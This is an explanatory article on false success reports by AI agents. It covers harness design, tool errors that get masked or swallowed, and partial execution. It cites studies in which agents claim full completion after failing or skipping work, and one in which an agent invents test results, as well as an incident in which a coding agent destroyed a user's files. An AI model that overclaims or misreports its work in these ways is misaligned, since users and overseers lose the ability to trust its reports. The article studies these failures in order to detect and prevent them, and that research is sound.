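# Partial execution, swallowed tool errors and ambiguous acknowledgments behind false success reports by AI agents

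## How an agent learns what its tool call did

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools in a loop and then reports to a user. People use agents to edit code, send messages, update records and book travel. Sometimes an agent reports that a task is complete when it is not, which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls false success. Three conditions outside the model can lead to such a report. Partial execution means that only some parts of an action took effect. A swallowed error is one that software dropped or masked before it reached the model. An ambiguous acknowledgment is a reply, or a silence, that doesn't show whether the action happened. All three affect the information the model receives about what its action did.

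### The model and the program around it

A language model only produces text, so it needs a second program, called the harness, to read a file or send an email. The harness passes a request to the model, interprets the text that comes back, performs any action the model has asked for and returns the result. It repeats this loop until the task is finished. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) defines the harness broadly to include the loop, the tools, the permission checks, the stored conversation and the display, but not the model or the internals of each tool. Joshi built a desktop harness named Crewroom and tested ten others by hand.

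*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, credits Trivedy with popularising the formula "agent = model + harness" in early 2026, in a series of engineering posts for LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. An untrue report can originate in either the model or the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists among a harness's functions the choice of what the model sees, how observations return to it, and how the system recovers from failures. Even a model that reasons perfectly can therefore give a false report if the harness passes it the wrong observation.

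A tool call is a request from the agent to a program or service, together with the reply. For each tool, a developer writes a short description of its name, purpose and arguments. The model can then write a request in that format, and other code carries it out. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, states that "[t]he model never runs anything on its own." Claude receives the tool's description and the result of the call, but never the tool's implementation. So if a messaging tool returns "ok" and its description does not explain the word, the model has no direct way to find out whether "ok" means that the message arrived or only that a server accepted it for sending.

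### One call, from request to report

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this process in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer. The harness first assembles a prompt from its instructions, the list of available tools and the user's message. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call. In one of Bolin's examples, the model requests a shell command that prints the file README.md from a particular folder, and the request includes an identifier. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation under the same identifier, and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which can now use the file's contents. This cycle can repeat for hundreds of calls.

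The agent loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. Bolin gives "I added the architecture.md you asked for" as a typical last message. Nothing in the basic loop compares that message with the files on disk, but builders can add a check. Some harnesses require the model to call a finishing tool, so the harness can look for unfinished background work before it accepts the last message. However, Joshi once saw a model write that it had run a check when it hadn't, and found no harness that would catch such a false statement while the agent was working.

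The format of the reply also requires little information. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a developer returns a result by giving the identifier of the call that it answers. The content of the result is optional, and so is the error flag, which the developer's code has to set to "true" if the tool failed. In the documentation's example, a weather service breaks down, the code passes on the error text with the flag set, and Claude tells the user that the weather data could not be retrieved. The same page also includes a valid sample result that contains only the identifier. A tool can produce this result whether it succeeded with nothing to print or failed silently.

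When a tool result leaves gaps, harnesses often fill them with their own text. Joshi describes one option, which is to replace an empty result with a message such as "(completed with no output)" so that it does not look like a failure. This helps with most commands, since many print nothing when they succeed. But if a command failed without printing anything, the message would be false, and the model would have nothing to check it against. Very long output creates a different problem. Some harnesses cut it off, while others save it to a file and give the model a preview, so the model may never receive an error near the end.

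Calls that end abnormally also need a substitute result, because each request must have exactly one answer. Joshi sorts the ways a call can end into 13 classes, and Crewroom's code distinguishes 21 outcomes within them, including calls that the user stopped or that never started. An optional flag with two values cannot distinguish so many outcomes, so any further detail has to be in the accompanying text, which someone must have written correctly in advance.

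### Three accounts that can disagree

What a tool call did can differ from what the harness recorded and from what the agent told the user. People who test agents have had to separate these, because a test that relied on the agent's own statement would be unreliable. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript (the complete record of outputs, tool calls and intermediate results) from the outcome (the final state of the environment). If a flight-booking agent ends its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. WebArena, a set of test tasks for agents that use a web browser, likewise checks that an order exists in the shop's own system rather than relying on the confirmation page.

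An agent's final message can contradict the rest of the transcript. For example, it may leave out a plain error that a tool returned twenty steps earlier. Anyone who reads the whole transcript can catch the mistake, and a tester can also inspect the database. An ordinary user often has only the final message, and delegated the task to avoid doing that checking.

A mistake about what a tool call did is harder to notice when the record itself is wrong. Joshi found a clear case in Crewroom, in the mode where the harness runs a single task from the command line and exits. The harness recorded that a command with a three-second time limit had timed out, but the command kept running until it finished, and the turn stayed open for 45 seconds. In another test, Joshi interrupted a 30-second command from the keyboard. The harness immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but the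 command completed anyway in all three runs.

An agent that repeated those records word for word would have wrongly told its user that the work was unfinished, through no error of its own. This is a false report of failure rather than success, but in both cases the record doesn't match what happened. The evidence comes from a single developer testing their own software, so it doesn't show how common the fault is across harnesses, but it does show that a timeout notice doesn't prove an action stopped.

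Crewroom handles crashes more carefully. It logs any call that could change something before the tool starts. If the harness crashes before a result arrives, the model later receives a substitute result that reads "outcome unknown, check before repeating". A call that had not started before the crash gets the same label, although "not run" would have been accurate and more useful.

The fault for a false success report depends on whether the record of the tool call was also wrong. If the record contains an error and the agent's report omits it, the model is at fault, and better training might help. If the record shows success but the action did not succeed, the model could have done better only by making another call to check. An experiment that counts false reports without separating these cases mixes the model's behaviour with the quality of its tools.

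### Action, response and state

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, give the problem a compact notation. They write a tool call as four items, (a, r, S, S′):

- a is the action that the agent dispatches
- r is the response that the tool returns to the agent
- S is the true state of the world before the action
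- S′ is the true state of the world after it.

Under this definition, a tool is atomic if and only if r ≡ (S → S′). The response r faithfully encodes the change from the old state S to the new state S′, so the action either visibly succeeds or visibly fails. The symbol ≡ means that someone who had only r could correctly work out what had happened to S. It does not mean literal equivalence, since a response is a piece of text or a status code and a change of state is an event in the world.

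The paper compares this to atomicity in databases, where a transaction either takes effect completely or leaves no trace. The comparison is only partial, because database atomicity concerns effects alone, while the paper's definition also covers the reply, which matters more for whether an agent's report is true. If a bank transfer goes through in full but the confirmation is lost on the way back, the transaction is atomic in the database sense, but the tool call is not atomic from the agent's side. Conversely, a mailing service that delivers two messages out of three and returns an exact list of failures breaks the database rule, but its reply accurately encodes the change of state, and an agent could base a true report on it.

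Much earlier work on tool use assumed that a tool's response reflects what happened. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues cite as examples Toolformer, a method for training models to decide which services to call and when, and several standard tests of agents. They give three reasons why the assumption fails for real tools.

Three things can mislead an agent about what its tool call did. The first is a network timeout. If the server's reply doesn't arrive within the time limit, the agent receives an error, though the server may already have carried out the action. The second is eventual consistency, a common design in which a service keeps several copies of its data and brings them into line over time. An agent that checks its work straight after a write may read a copy that hasn't been updated and see the old state, even though the write succeeded. The third is partial execution. A service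 may apply some parts of a compound action, hit an internal error on the rest, and still return HTTP 200, the standard web code for success.

Another program may also change the state after the agent last observed it and before the agent's action arrives, so the action may no longer be suitable.

This can happen even when the software is well written. Designers of distributed systems, which spread work across many machines, often relax these guarantees on purpose so that the service stays available when a machine or link is down. The authors describe the result as two separate channels: an effect channel, through which an action changes the world, and a response channel, through which the agent learns what happened. Either can fail without the other. An agent that treats "no response" as "no effect" will tend to repeat actions that have already succeeded, so the authors' remedy checks the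 state of the world before any retry.

The notation has no separate symbol for what the harness does to a reply before it reaches the model, or for the agent's final report. Both matter for false success because either can introduce an error that misleads the user, even when the tool returns an accurate r.

### Three outposts

Armed forces have particular reason to care what an agent's tool call did, because they are adopting AI agents and their networks lose messages. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that Pentagon staff had used the department's AI platform to build 100,000 agents. The Pentagon's Agent Network scans intelligence and operational systems, and Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, described agents working under human oversight inside the Army's part of the defence network. Daniels (2026),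 in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to presume poor or no connectivity in most future operations. The U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat* describes tests of the Army's new command network under simulated jamming.

Suppose a headquarters has an agent for sending orders. At 17:00 a staff officer tells it to order outposts A, B and C to move before 18:00, and then to confirm that all three have the order. The agent has one tool, which hands a message to a gateway, the server that routes traffic to the outposts. In the starting state S, no outpost has the order. Each call should lead to a state S′ in which the order is in the inbox of the outpost it is addressed to. S′ does not require anyone there to have read or obeyed the order.

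The call for A succeeds. The gateway rejects B's outdated address but still returns a success status. The harness gets no response to the call for C within its time limit and passes this on to the agent. The agent then reports "all three notified".

| Outpost | State after the call | Reply that reaches the agent | "Notified" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Order delivered | Success | True |
| B | No order delivered | Success | False |
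| C | Delivered or not; the headquarters cannot tell | Timed out | Unsupported |

Only the call for A behaved atomically. The reply for B described a change that never took place. The reply for C could mean either that the order got through and only the acknowledgment was lost, or that the outpost never received anything. If the three calls count as a single task, that task is at best two-thirds complete, and A may move on its own while the officer believes all three are moving.

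The agent is more to blame for its claim about C than for its claim about B. It had received only a timeout notice for C, so "notified" would have been unsupported even if the order had arrived. For B, it repeated what the gateway had returned. A more careful agent with the same replies would have reported that A and B had the order and that C might not. The officer would then have known to radio C, but B would still have had no orders at 18:00.

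## What counts as a false success report, and how common it is

In the outpost example, the agent reported "all three notified", which was false about B and a guess about C. Counting reports like this requires judging separately what the agent claimed and what happened.

### Comparing the claim with the world

*MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting agents whose reports don't match their work, writes the two judgements as numbers. φ_exec is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. φ_report is 1 if the final report claims completion and 0 otherwise. A run contains a false completion report when φ_report > φ_exec, meaning that the agent claimed completion without completing the task, whatever it intended. If both are 0, the agent failed and admitted it, an honest failure that *MCAIR* counts as faithful.

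*MCAIR* judges execution from the record of the run, while Advani, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compares the claim with the state of the environment. The choice matters for outpost B because the record supports "notified" and only checking the inbox would show that the claim was false. If C's order did arrive, the agent's guess was true and doesn't count as a false success.

Advani puts closing messages that are hard to classify in a third class, "ambiguous". For example, an agent might write that a return "has been submitted" and then ask whether it should proceed.

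An agent can also claim an action it never attempted. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested four models as assistants. When they had no tools, 8.7% of their replies claimed an action that never happened, such as "Done! I've set a reminder". When they had a memory tool, 10.4% of replies reported saving a preference when the assistant had not called the tool to save it. These are false successes, but a misleading tool reply did not cause them, because the tool never ran.

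An agent can also fail a task and report truthfully on what it did. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asked a fictional insurer's AI agent for more time to pay an overdue $210. Company policy allowed two such arrangements in twelve months, and the customer had already used both. The agent granted a third and said so. The run failed because the agent should have refused, but the report was true because the customer did receive the extension.

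### Hard cases

Suppose an agent reports "message sent" when the message is still in a queue. Whether this is false depends on the postcondition, a checkable statement of what must be true if the action succeeded. The report is true if the postcondition is "the gateway has accepted the message", but false if it is "the order is in the outpost's inbox". The staff officer asked the agent to confirm that all three outposts had the order, so giving "sent" as that confirmation would be a false success report. Testers should define the postcondition before the run, because otherwise they could choose one afterwards that makes almost any report true.

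True statements about part of a task are harder to classify. An agent that updates two records out of three and writes "I updated the first two" has not claimed to be finished, but its user may assume that the third needed no change. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) separate three kinds of report on unfinished work: an admission discloses the gap, an omission leaves it out, and an explicit overclaim asserts full coverage. They asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, then used the tool calls to check which files each agent had read, counting a file as read if the agent had read at least one line of it.

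In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It admitted this in 19.6% of those runs, did not mention it in 27.5% (omissions) and explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% (overclaims). The researchers had not broken any tools, and every set of files was small enough for the models to read in full. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest combined rate of omissions and overclaims (59.0% of its incomplete runs) and GPT-5.6-luna the highest (96.2%). The overclaims are plainly false success reports. The omissions are misleading, but they are false only if silence counts as a claim, so they are better counted separately.

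Partly completed work can easily be mistaken for a finished task. In a customer-service run from *GAUGE* (2026), a simulated customer asked for every pending T-shirt order to be changed to the same colour, size and style. The agent got 12 of 13 tool calls right but left one pending order unchanged. It still announced, "Both modifications have been completed successfully." That may have been true of the changes it made, but the customer had asked for all pending orders to be changed, so it was a false claim of completion. The customer left satisfied, and a human panel rated the run 5.5 out of 7.

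Whether a success report is false also depends on when the state is checked. For example, a browser agent might be asked to log in to a website. It enters the username and password, clicks the login button, and correctly takes the logout link that appears as evidence that it has logged in. It then clicks that link, which logs it out, and cites the login link that reappears as proof of success. Every click worked as designed, and a check one step earlier would have found the user logged in. The report is still a false success because it describes the state at the time of reporting, when the user is logged out.

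### Two large counts

Advani used two existing test sets. The larger, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Advani took 9,876 recorded runs from its public leaderboard, covering eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. All eight are weaker than the best models of December 2026. The benchmark gives a run a reward of 1 if the final state matches the expected one and 0 otherwise, and 1,730 runs got 0.

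Advani classified the failed runs by searching the agent's last message for two sets of phrases. The first set signals completion ("successfully", "has been", "you're all set"), and the second signals an admission or a hand-off ("I cannot", "shall I proceed", a transfer to a human). A failed run counts as a false success if only the first set matches, an honest failure if only the second does, and ambiguous if both or neither match. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs.

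A human then read 200 of the failed runs, half from each of the two main classes, and classified 91.5% of them the same way the phrase search had. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86. Most disagreements involved messages the human found ambiguous.

The method probably still overcounts, because it treats the words "has been" as a claim of completion. It would have counted the insurance agent's accurate message as a false success because the message included "your identity has been fully verified". Some of Advani's 616 cases may also be wrong actions that the agent described correctly.

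| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of failures. (Elsewhere in the paper, the retail figure is 48%.) The share of failures that were false successes varied even more between models than between airline and retail. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in these runs it tended to reason that an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

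False successes are less common in telecom than in the airline and retail tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act and can check the result, for example by seeing whether a phone works, while in the other two only the agent can change the records. A telecom agent that announces a repair too early may therefore hear at once that the fault is still there. Advani offers this as a hypothesis, since there is only one such domain and it has just 15 false successes. The phrase search could also have missed some telecom claims, such as "Your data connection is working now", which matches neither set of phrases. But such messages would fall in the ambiguous class, which holds only 18% of telecom failures, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

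The second test set, AppWorld, doesn't require interpreting the agents' language, because they record "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish. Their tasks use simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agents ran on old models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder). Advani kept only the two agent designs that ever recorded "fail", because the other two recorded "success" every time they finished. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 1,425 (75.8%) were recorded as "success".

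That figure leaves out 1,042 runs across the two designs that stopped without recording a status. If all of them failed, false successes would make up about 49% of failures.

### Share of failures, claims or runs

The percentage of failures that an agent reports as successes does not show how often users receive false reports, because that also depends on how often the agent fails. An agent that fails in 2% of runs and reports 90% of those failures as successes produces 1.8 false reports per hundred runs. One that fails in 40% of runs and reports only 20% of those failures as successes produces eight. Advani's 616 cases are 35.6% of failures on tau2-bench but 6.2% of all runs. The share of runs is about 10% in airline and retail and 0.4% in telecom.

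A user who reads "done" needs a third number, the share of completion claims that are false. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports this share for much newer agents, which controlled simulated robot arms through software tools. The 30 tasks included building a house from a picture and finding a fake coin with a balance. The agent decided for itself when it was finished, and a separate program judged the outcome from the recorded movements.

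| Tasks and agents | False success as share of failures | Share of completion claims | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, eight models (Advani) | 35.6% | – | 6.2% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs (Advani) | 75.8% | 71% | 41% |
| Robot tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code (Bai and colleagues) | 82.1% | 26.0% | 25% |
| Robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra in Codex (Bai and colleagues) | 70.9% | 21.8% | 20% |

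The whole-number percentages are calculated from the papers' published counts and rates. The AppWorld share of failures covers only runs with a recorded status. The tasks differ too much to support a ranking of the models. In the third row, 82% and 26% both describe Claude Opus 5.5, which rarely admitted a failure but usually succeeded, so most of its claims were true.

The share of false claims rises on harder tasks. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered web tasks to make them harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete in 99–100% of the altered runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed.

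### Why model judges missed it

A common way to monitor agents is to have a second language model, called a judge, read the transcript and decide whether the task succeeded. Advani tried five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on 295 tau2-bench runs, and turned each judge's answer into a score for how likely the run was to have failed.

AUROC measured each judge's skill. It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best result across all judges and prompts was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions, so a lack of information about the task doesn't explain the weak results.

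Confident wording seems to explain some of the judges' errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with language admitting failure 0.27 to 0.36 points more likely to have failed than runs with language claiming completion, regardless of the actual outcome. However, hiding the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640, so the judges also performed poorly on the rest of the transcript.

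Advani reports a similar weakness on AppWorld, where the best judge scored 0.537, but this evidence is less convincing. The test compared false successes with honest failures and asked judges whether the task was complete. The task was incomplete in both groups, so a perfect judge would give both high failure scores and end up near 0.5.

A much simpler program did better than the judges on tau2-bench. Using labelled runs, which the judges did not have, it learned which words and word pairs tend to accompany false success. Its AUROC was about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data, but fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. If a company reviewed the 10% of runs that looked most suspicious, the program would catch 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%, though half of the program's flags would be false alarms.

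Newer judges with direct evidence of the outcome look more capable. Bai and colleagues showed a fresh judge the final camera images that the robot agent had already received. It detected 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The Codex judge was the same model as the agent, but without the task history. These detection rates can't be compared directly with an AUROC because they don't measure how many true successes the judge would reject.

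*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports both sides of that trade-off for a verifier that checks finished retail tasks. The verifier rejected 61% of wrong outcomes and 17% of correct ones. The share of runs in which the agent claimed completion and a wrong result got through fell from 58.3% in a minimal setup to 21.0% with the verifier.

### Failed tools and untouched records

ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft and several universities, measures how often an agent makes plausible tool calls but still produces the wrong result. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent checks the reservation and says it has added the request, but the special-requests field in the booking stays empty.

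The full test has 507 business workflows, and each model attempts each one 20 times. After every run, a program compares the database with the expected result. Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra 58.3%. Across 12 models, they counted 79,853 failures in 121,680 runs. In 80.88% of these failures, the agent ended the conversation normally after at least one call that changed data. In 67.24%, the last tool reply also contained no explicit error. Nearly every failure (98.95%) left a database that differed from the expected one. So in a little over half of all runs, the agent changed data and ended the conversation normally, but the database was wrong.

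The figures show how many failures someone could miss by looking only at the tool calls and how the conversation ended. They are not a rate of false success, because an agent that honestly refuses a request can also end the conversation normally, and for 477 of the 507 tasks the graders ignored what the final message said.

Li and colleagues also sorted failures by type. On average across 14 models, 79.9% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. In 10.3%, the agent made a wrong change, and in 7.0% it left the user's request unresolved. In 2.9%, it looked up information but never attempted the required change.

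One of the tool-error cases is a clear false success. An employee who had read access to an internal application wanted write access. The tool refused the upgrade with an explicit error saying that the employee already had access, but the agent replied that it had updated the access "accordingly". The model had received the error, so the false report was the model's fault. This may be unusual, because *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that whether agents invent values after a tool failure depends mainly on whether the tool's reply declares the failure.

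These percentages may exaggerate how much more failed tools matter than inaction, because a run goes into the tool-error class if it contains any unrecovered error, even if the agent also never attempted the required change. The 2.9% is therefore a minimum for agents that changed nothing. That figure also includes runs without a false claim, such as one in which the agent accurately described an open support ticket but failed to put it on hold.

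In AppWorld, by contrast, Advani found that a long series of read requests followed directly by a report of success was among the strongest signs of a false success. For instance, the agent would look through payment records or saved songs and then declare the task complete. Repeated attempts to write were a sign of honest failure. These patterns helped a program sort the runs, but Advani does not say what share of false successes had no write request.

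The evidence shows that many false successes involve no tool failure, but it does not support a single split between failed tools and agents that changed nothing. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, the tools worked and the agents stopped early. In the robot tasks, Bai and colleagues found that Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex 92.1%. When they told Claude Code that an individual grasp or placement had failed, the share of failed runs that ended in a claim of success fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, but with 16 failures in each group, that is a difference of one run.

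## Errors lost between the tool and the model

In the access request from Microsoft's ThinkingBox, the model received the tool's explicit error and still reported success. Often, though, software between the tool and the model drops the error or turns it into something that looks like an ordinary result. This can happen in the shell that runs a command, in the code around a web service, in the protocol that carries the reply, or in the harness. A program can also end normally without having done what the agent asked.

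### Exit status and pipelines

A command-line program prints text while it runs and returns a number, its exit status, when it ends. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that returns this number unchanged and marks every non-zero result as an error so that the model notices the failure. This works only if the exit status comes from the command whose success matters.

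A command's failure is often lost in a pipeline, which sends the output of one command into another. By default, the shell returns only the last command's exit status. Coding agents often pipe long test output into `tail`, a program that prints the last few lines. If the tests fail, `tail` still prints its lines and returns 0, so the shell returns 0 for the whole pipeline.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested coding agents with an instruction file that contained an outdated test command. The test program, pytest, found no tests and exited with an error, but the agents had piped its output through tail or a similar program, so the shell reported success. In 19 of 40 such runs with Claude Sonnet, the agent's first check of its bug fix ran no tests. In 16 of 38 runs, Claude Haiku also redirected the error text to a destination that discards it. The outdated command didn't affect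 whether the agents fixed the bug, but it made untested fixes look tested. The researchers suggest a shell setting called pipefail, which makes the whole pipeline fail if any part of it fails. They did not test it, and it can't recover error text that the agent has discarded.

Some commands fail without printing anything. In a run from *Failure as a Process* (2026), an agent tried to change into a project's folder at its second step. The command failed with no output, but the agent took the empty result for success and began building a website in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when a version-control command reported that the folder was not a repository.

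A similar mistake may have destroyed a user's files in July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, had asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, the command to create the folder failed and the agent carried on as if the folder existed. On Windows, moving a file to a destination that doesn't exist renames the file instead. According to a news account in the database, each file therefore took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left.

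Slashdot quotes Gupta's post, in which the agent acknowledges the loss and attributes it to the folder command. The agent only guessed afterwards that the command had failed silently, so the case doesn't establish that an error was lost before it reached the model. The agent may have received an error and misread it. Either way, listing the destination before the first move would have shown that the folder didn't exist.

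### Wrappers and web replies

Most tools other than the shell are wrappers, short pieces of code that developers write around another service. Suppose a wrapper looks up a user's calendar. When the calendar service is down, the request raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the program unless some code catches it. To keep the agent from crashing, the developer has made the wrapper catch the exception and return an empty list. The wrapper also returns an empty list when the user has no appointments, so the agent tells the user that the afternoon is free.

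Programmers wrote code that mishandled errors long before there were AI agents. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems, including the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of those, the software explicitly signalled a non-fatal error and other code then mishandled it. About a third of the catastrophic failures were caused by trivial mistakes in the error-handling code, such as a handler that was empty or only logged the error.

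A language model adds a further risk because it can turn a stray error into a convincing story. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. In one incident, a logging bug saved a web error page where a later job expected news. The model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and the system delivered it as a routine digest.

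Wu documented 22 silent failures in eight weeks and attributed five to errors that some layer had swallowed or stripped of their cause. Those five stayed hidden for hours or days. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but a person reading its output discovered about 70% of the failures. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because they come from one system whose owner classified the incidents with the help of an AI model.

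Some web services return the success code, 200, for any request they manage to process and describe any failure in the body of the reply. In the outpost example, the gateway might answer the call for B with status 200 and the text "rejected: unknown address". A wrapper that checks only the status and returns "ok" would discard the only sign that B had no orders. Passing the whole body to the model would preserve that sign and add only a few words to its input.

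That repair doesn't help when the service doesn't detect the problem. *SHIELDA* (2025) cites a photo-upload service that accepted an invalid web address and returned status 200. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent the same search to a commercial service twice, changing only how they spelled a job title. The search returned 28,417 results for "vp" and none for "vice_president". Both replies had status 200 and no error field, so even a well-written wrapper would have had no error to pass on.

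### The error mark in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard in which a server offers tools and a client, usually part of the harness, calls them for the model. The protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the specification dated 28 July 2026, defines two ways to report an error.

Protocol errors include server errors and problems with the request itself, such as naming an unknown tool. The client may show protocol errors to the model but doesn't have to.

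A tool execution error means that the tool couldn't carry out the request, perhaps because an outside service failed or a date was in the past. The server then returns an ordinary result with text explaining the problem and its isError field set to "true". Clients "should" give these errors to the model, but the specification doesn't require it, so a client can follow the protocol and still withhold a correctly marked error.

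A server developer's choice between a protocol error and a tool execution error can affect whether the model sees the failure. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for TypeScript developers, describes a protocol error as a response "the model never sees". The protocol's designers reclassified invalid inputs as tool execution errors for this reason. According to Model Context Protocol's *input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a model that receives the error message can correct its request and try again without human help.

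If the server omits the isError field, a tool call counts as successful, according to the Model Context Protocol's PHP reference page, *CallToolResult implements ResultInterface*. A Go version of the protocol's code has the same default. Some examples of successful results in the specification also omit the field, so a client can't treat its absence as suspicious.

The effect of a missing error mark depends on the rest of the reply. If the text is "connection refused", the model may still work out that the call failed, although harness code that checks only the mark will count a success. If the text is empty or just "done", nothing in the reply shows that the call failed. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists success responses after a tool has failed among its faults.

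A server can also publish a schema, a formal description of what its results should look like, and the specification recommends that clients check results against it. This check catches a reply with a missing field, but it wouldn't catch the calendar wrapper's empty list, which satisfies a schema that requires a list.

### Shortened output and sub-agents

When a command's output exceeds 30,000 characters, the harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps only the first 10,000 and the last 10,000. The model would receive a fifth of a 100,000-character build log. Keeping both ends is sensible, since the end often has a summary, but the model would not see a warning in the middle that one component was skipped.

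A harness may misreport its own work. *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user's complaint about Google's Antigravity coding tool, describes an "Accept all" operation that finished without writing the agent's edits to disk. The agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, reported success and supplied test results for code that wasn't there. Nobody has confirmed the account. If it is accurate, the lost write explains the false report of success, but the model would have invented the test results itself.

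Errors can also disappear when a main agent hands part of a task to a sub-agent, as some harnesses allow. The sub-agent has its own conversation and returns a summary, normally without the tool calls behind it. If the sub-agent leaves an error out of the summary, the main agent receives a false report of success as an ordinary tool result.

Even an accurate summary can go out of date almost immediately. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a test program that logged its own activity every two seconds, and had a sub-agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, start it in the harness's background mode. The program needed 150 seconds, but the harness killed it after two to six seconds, when the sub-agent finished, and notified nobody. An accurate summary such as "the backup is running" would have become false moments after the sub-agent wrote it.

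### Questions that nobody answers

Yang and colleagues mainly study a failure that may produce no error at all. Many commands prompt for input before they act, such as confirmation that files should be deleted, a passphrase, or text in an editor. A person at a keyboard would reply. When an agent runs the command, the harness determines what the program receives instead, and the result usually doesn't show the agent that there was a prompt.

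The researchers collected 158 commands, from 77 programs, that would normally open a prompt, an editor or a similar display. They ran each command three times under each of up to three conditions. With closed input, the program immediately read an end-of-file signal, meaning no reply would come. With an open pipe, the program could receive a reply, but nobody sent one. With a terminal, the program ran as it would on a person's screen, but nobody typed. After each run, a separate check determined whether the action had happened. Windows commands had no terminal condition, and a few other runs had no usable outcome, so the totals differ.

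| What happened without a reply | Closed input (156) | Open pipe (157) | Terminal (125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited until stopped | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Failed with a non-zero status | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Returned 0 without doing the action | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Acted without confirmation | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Finished without needing a reply | 31 | 13 | 2 |

With closed input, just over half of the commands failed with a status that a harness can pass on, as a developer would hope. Another 18 (11.5%) returned 0 without acting, which can lead an agent to report success falsely. These included Docker's clean-up command, which removed nothing, and the interactive delete command, rm -i, which left every file in place. A further 12 acted without confirmation, which is a different danger. For instance, ssh-keygen, which creates keys for logging in to other machines, wrote a key with an empty passphrase.

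The closed-input column would usually apply to an agent. Yang and colleagues tested eight harnesses on Linux: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent, Goose, Aider and Terminus 2. When no terminal was attached, all except Terminus 2 closed the input of a plain command. Some harnesses also supply the user's response automatically. Claude Code sets git's editor to a program that does nothing, so a command that should have let someone review a change to the project's history went ahead and returned 0. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* sends "yes" to certain package-manager commands.

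It is harder to judge how much this matters in practice. The researchers examined 91,469 tool calls by agents working for six developers at one company. The harness stopped only 81 of the 52,953 shell calls at a time limit, and at least 27 of those 81 were loops the agent had written to wait for other work. The agents also ran 2,910 commands just to check whether a process was still running.

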